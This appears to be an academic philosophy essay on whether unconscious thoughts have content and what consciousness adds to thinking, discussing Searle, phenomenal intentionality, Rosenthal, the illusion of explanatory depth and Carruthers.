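Searle faces another difficulty, which bears directly on the argument from content. If unconscious states consist only of activity in neurons, and that activity has no aspectual shape, it is hard to see how an unconscious thought could have effects because of its content. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) argues that on Searle's view these states lack the aspectual shape they would need to explain anything psychologically. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, finds much the same conflict. If Ben unconsciously thinks of the train as the 5:10, that ought to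 help explain why he plans to reach the station by 5:00. But the fact that his brain could have produced a conscious thought of the 5:10 does little to explain his plan if it didn't produce one.

Searle could answer that the neurons explain Ben's plan, and that we describe them by the conscious thought they can cause. That answer would be consistent, but it would give up the ordinary idea that Ben made the plan because of what he thought.

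Even if the connection principle is true, it hardly affects the examples Rosenthal relies on. Searle wants to exclude states that nobody could ever become aware of, but Anna could have become aware of her thought about the rain if her sister had asked what was on her mind.

### Getting content from experience

Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, say that for several decades philosophers widely assumed that what a mental state is about is independent of what it is like to be in it. A growing number, including Searle, reject this and think that content ultimately comes from felt experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most of them hold that every state with content either is an experience or gets its content at least partly from experiences. A few hold that only experiences have content. Bourget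 (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, argues that conscious experiences are exactly those states that don't get their content from anything else.

In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an influential argument for deriving content from experience. They begin with two observations. The first is that perceptual experience already presents the world as being a certain way. When you see a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen looks as if it is in a certain place. The second is that conscious thinking has a feel that varies with what you are thinking. For example, they say there is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

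Now imagine two creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. One might be Anna, and the other a brain in a vat to which a computer feeds the signals that Anna's brain receives. The encyclopedia sets out the argument in steps like these:

1. The two creatures' perceptual experiences share many of their contents.
2. So the creatures have the same beliefs about what they perceive, since they also share the experience of accepting that things are as they look.
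3. So they share many other beliefs, which have a feel of their own and connect with the beliefs about what they perceive.
4. So experience fixes much of what they think.

This would show at most that *some* content comes from experience, and would show nothing yet about unconscious thoughts. Experience might also come from content. Brie Gertler, objecting to a related argument by Charles Siewert, suggested that states with certain contents may automatically give rise to certain experiences. The two creatures would then have matching experiences because they had matching thoughts.

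Another argument is that only experience could make the content of thoughts as definite as it is. Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. Her answers so far fit both addition and a rule that Saul Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. What makes it true that she has been adding all along? Her astonishment if she heard that 60 plus 70 is 5 would count against quus, but a sceptic can always invent a similar rule for numbers too large for anybody to add. If facts about her brain and behaviour can't settle which rule she has been following, perhaps the experience of thinking about addition does. Woodward goes further and argues that causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything.

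This argument implies that Anna's experience is something over and above the physical facts, since her experience is supposed to settle what she means when all the physical facts leave that open. Many philosophers would sooner conclude that the physical facts settle more than the sceptic allows, or that what people mean is a little less definite than it seems. The argument also requires thinking about addition to feel different from thinking about quus, which is not obvious to everyone who tries the comparison.

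Philosophers who derive content from experience disagree about thoughts like Anna's. Horgan and Tienson allow that states outside experience can get content from their connections with experiences. Anna's thought might be about rain partly because it tends to arise when she hears rain and would make her surprised to see a dry garden. Horgan and Tienson's account is close to Rosenthal's, except that it requires some of the connected states to be experiences. If they are right, the thought had its content even while Anna was unaware of it, and Rosenthal can keep his conclusion about function.

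Kriegel says instead that a state outside experience has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would give it, and that this content comes from the interpreter's own experiences. On this view Anna's thought can easily be about rain, although it is odd that this should depend on an interpreter who need not exist. If the interpreter works out what she was thinking partly from the plan she made, it is also less clear that she made the plan *because* of what she was thinking.

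According to the encyclopedia, Angela Mendelovici denies that states outside experience have any content, but suggests that some unconscious processes may involve experiences the person is unaware of. Anna's thought might be one of these. Rosenthal would not call it conscious, but it would still support his argument, because it would have content and lead to her plan without her being aware of it. If the thought is not an experience, then on Mendelovici's view it has no content and Rosenthal's premise is false. Mendelovici would then have to explain why Anna's plan suited the weather so well without saying that Anna had thought about the weather.

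So his argument fails only if unconscious states have no content, or if their content makes no difference to what they cause. Otherwise both sides can agree that content guides reasoning. Bourget (2017), in *The Rational Role of Experience*, starts from much the same idea as Rosenthal, that people respond to the content of their thoughts, for instance by noticing that two thoughts are inconsistent.

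A more direct objection is that the view denies thoughts to creatures that have them. Lennon, who holds that thinking is an experience whose character determines what the thought is about, answers four versions of this objection. One of them appeals to psychological research on unconscious thought, and is somewhat weaker now that the unconscious thought advantage has failed to replicate. But that failure doesn't explain where the cook's answer came from.

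### Understanding thoughts by way of speech

In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) approaches the dispute by asking where people get the concepts they need to describe thoughts and be aware of them. Many people assume that consciousness provides these concepts by showing them their thoughts directly. He replies that consciousness has to use such concepts, and that nobody has explained how it could create them.

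Rosenthal grants that people's awareness of their own thoughts seems direct, but he says that appearances never reveal how they are related to the things that appear. A voice on a good telephone line does not reveal the equipment that carries it. Sellars gave the name "Myth of the Given" to the idea that being directly aware of something is enough to reveal what kind of thing it is, as a seal leaves its image in melted wax. Rosenthal thinks this idea is the main reason people resist his account.

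Rosenthal's alternative develops Sellars's story about people who posit thoughts to explain one another's remarks. He explains that these people can understand a remark such as "it's raining" without any idea of what goes on inside the speaker, by learning how it connects with other remarks, people's actions and the weather. Although thoughts exist before the remarks that express them, people understand the remarks first. He compares thoughts to genes, which biologists posited as carriers of inherited traits and could observe only later.

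He also argues that if Anna had learned what thoughts are through introspection, she would have no reason to count what goes on in Ben as the same kind of thing. She understands Ben's thoughts by their causes and effects, and she cannot learn the causes and effects of her own thoughts through introspection.

All this assumes that people can understand a remark without already understanding the speaker's intentions. On Paul Grice's influential account they can't, because what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends a listener to believe. Rosenthal answers with a case of lying. Suppose Ben scratches his neighbour's car and tells her that he didn't. On Grice's account, Ben means that he didn't scratch it, since he wants her to believe so. Rosenthal says that Ben's words keep their usual meaning but that Ben himself means nothing by them and only pretends to express a thought. This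 is hard to accept, as most people would say that Ben lied because he meant what he said. Rosenthal also replies, more simply, that people can mean something when they aren't trying to communicate.

If thoughts resemble remarks, then a thought's content depends on how it connects with other thoughts, perception and behaviour. Fodor and Lepore object to theories of this kind because no two people have exactly the same set of thoughts. If everything else Anna believes affects the content of her thought about rain, her sister can never think quite the same thing. Rosenthal accepts this but thinks it is harmless. He thinks two people's thoughts can have the same content in the relaxed sense in which we call two shirts the same colour, although the shirts probably differ in ways nobody can see.

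He mentions artificial intelligence once, suggesting that his account may help explain some shortcomings of large language models, whose internal connections he calls "highly limited and local". He gives no examples, and he submitted the paper in 2024, so the remark may not apply to later systems. On his account, whether such a system thinks depends on how its states connect with one another, with perception and with behaviour. Someone who believes that all content derives from experience would first have to find out whether the system has any experiences.

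Rosenthal cites research on tool use by crows and deduction by infants to support his view that creatures without language have thoughts. He says that a state with the right connections is a thought even if it never becomes conscious. If so, not every thought is conscious, and probably not every thought could become conscious.

However, the paper is an incomplete reply to those who derive content from experience. Its main argument is about how people come to *understand* thoughts, whereas his opponents make a claim about what gives thoughts their content. He criticises Searle for confusing what thoughts are with how we know about them. By the same standard, he can't conclude that content doesn't depend on experience just because people don't learn about content from experience. To reach that conclusion, he needs his positive theory that connections alone are enough for content, but he doesn't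 discuss the argument that connections don't settle whether Anna is adding.

Rosenthal says that since not all thoughts are conscious, it could have been that none were. This doesn't follow. Some people live entirely on borrowed money, but not everyone could. Similarly, if unconscious thoughts get their content from conscious experiences, they couldn't exist without those experiences. Rosenthal may be right that unconscious thoughts don't depend on experiences in this way, but his examples of unconscious thinking can't show it.

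### Grasping what you believe

People often say they understand something when they only feel that they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published evidence that this feeling is a poor guide to what people can explain. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how things such as zips, locks and flush toilets work. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these things work, they rated their understanding lower.

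Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later studies found no similar drop in confidence when people had to write out recipes or the plots of films. In a 2006 study by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, more than a third of non-cyclists made serious mistakes about a bicycle's frame, pedals or chain. Some people put the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

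People can also have the ability without the feeling. Those who have learned a hidden sequence of key presses may predict the next one correctly and still bet very little on their prediction. The feeling may still be useful, but only as far as it is accurate. For example, a student might use it to decide when to stop revising.

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes between believing something and grasping it. Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, and may be able to infer that they match fire engines and that a green one isn't ripe yet. But according to Bourget, she doesn't *grasp* that tomatoes are red. He considers whether the difference lies in the inferences a person can make or in their conscious experience, and argues that experience is the more plausible answer.

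Colour is a favourable example for him because it is closely tied to what people see. It is much harder to say which experience Anna needs to grasp that there will be no match. She may picture an empty field, but someone who pictures nothing seems able to grasp it equally well. Hu argues that people can grasp things without such experience, and proposes that to grasp something is to think about it in a way that lets you work out what would follow if things were different. Anna grasps that rain has stopped the match if she can see that it would have gone ahead under a roof. On this account, experience can help people grasp something but is not always necessary.

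*Why Mary left her room* accepts Bourget's arguments and adds that people often don't act on a belief until they experience it in some way. A smoker may believe for years that smoking causes lung disease but quit only after visiting a friend in hospital. If such cases are common, experience does something important that inference alone doesn't.

But this function doesn't come from awareness of one's thoughts. The smoker may have been fully aware of his belief every time he lit a cigarette, but that awareness didn't give him the vivid experience of the disease that he lacked. Similarly, a person who has never seen colours can be perfectly aware of thinking that tomatoes are red. Bourget could therefore be right that understanding includes a conscious grasp, even if Rosenthal is right that being aware of one's thoughts makes little difference.

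### Whether anyone has a conscious judgement

Carruthers holds that people are conscious only of the images, feelings and inner speech that accompany their judgements and decisions, never of the judgements and decisions themselves. In his view, a thought could be conscious only if it were available to the rest of the mind without interpretation. But the brain makes something that widely available only if it has a sensory form, such as a picture or a sound, and a judgement that there will be no match has no such form. Anna may be conscious of the inner words "no cricket, then", but she has to interpret them, however quickly, to know what she has concluded.

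Carruthers has a separate argument about decisions. Suppose Ben says to himself, "I'll borrow the car." If that sentence were his decision, it should settle what he is going to do. But Carruthers thinks it leads to action only if Ben also believes he has decided and wants to do what he has decided. So the sentence doesn't settle the matter by itself, and the event that does is unconscious.

One might reply that people make promises simply by saying certain words, even though a promise, too, has its effects only if the person wants to keep it. Perhaps Ben makes his decision by saying the sentence to himself, and the rest is needed only to carry it out. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a promise binds Ben to somebody else, while he can drop a decision whenever he likes.

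In The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017), the philosopher Michelle Montague argues that either thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images or other sensations, or there is no conscious thought. She finds it incredible that there is no conscious thought, so she accepts that thinking has its own feel. Carruthers holds that there is no conscious thought. Forrest (2022) gives him some support in *Is All Phenomenology Presentational?*, arguing that all felt experience presents something to the person and that merely entertaining a thought would not. Rosenthal can reject both options, because in his theory a thought needs no feel of its own to be conscious, and awareness that comes from unconscious interpretation is enough.

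If Carruthers is right, no judgements or decisions are conscious, so the question of what consciousness adds to them does not arise. All of Anna's conclusions would be unconscious, even those she reached by careful deliberation. In that sense, unconscious reasoning would produce science and law as well as everyday decisions such as going to the paint shop. People could still ask whether inner speech and images help them reason, and whether it helps to know what they have concluded.

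Searle holds that a state that could never be conscious is not a thought, while Carruthers holds that no judgement or decision could ever be conscious. If both were right, nobody would ever judge or decide anything. People plainly do judge that it is raining and decide to stay in, so at least one of these views is false. Rosenthal rejects both because he thinks that some judgements can be conscious, but that a state can be a judgement even if it could never be conscious.
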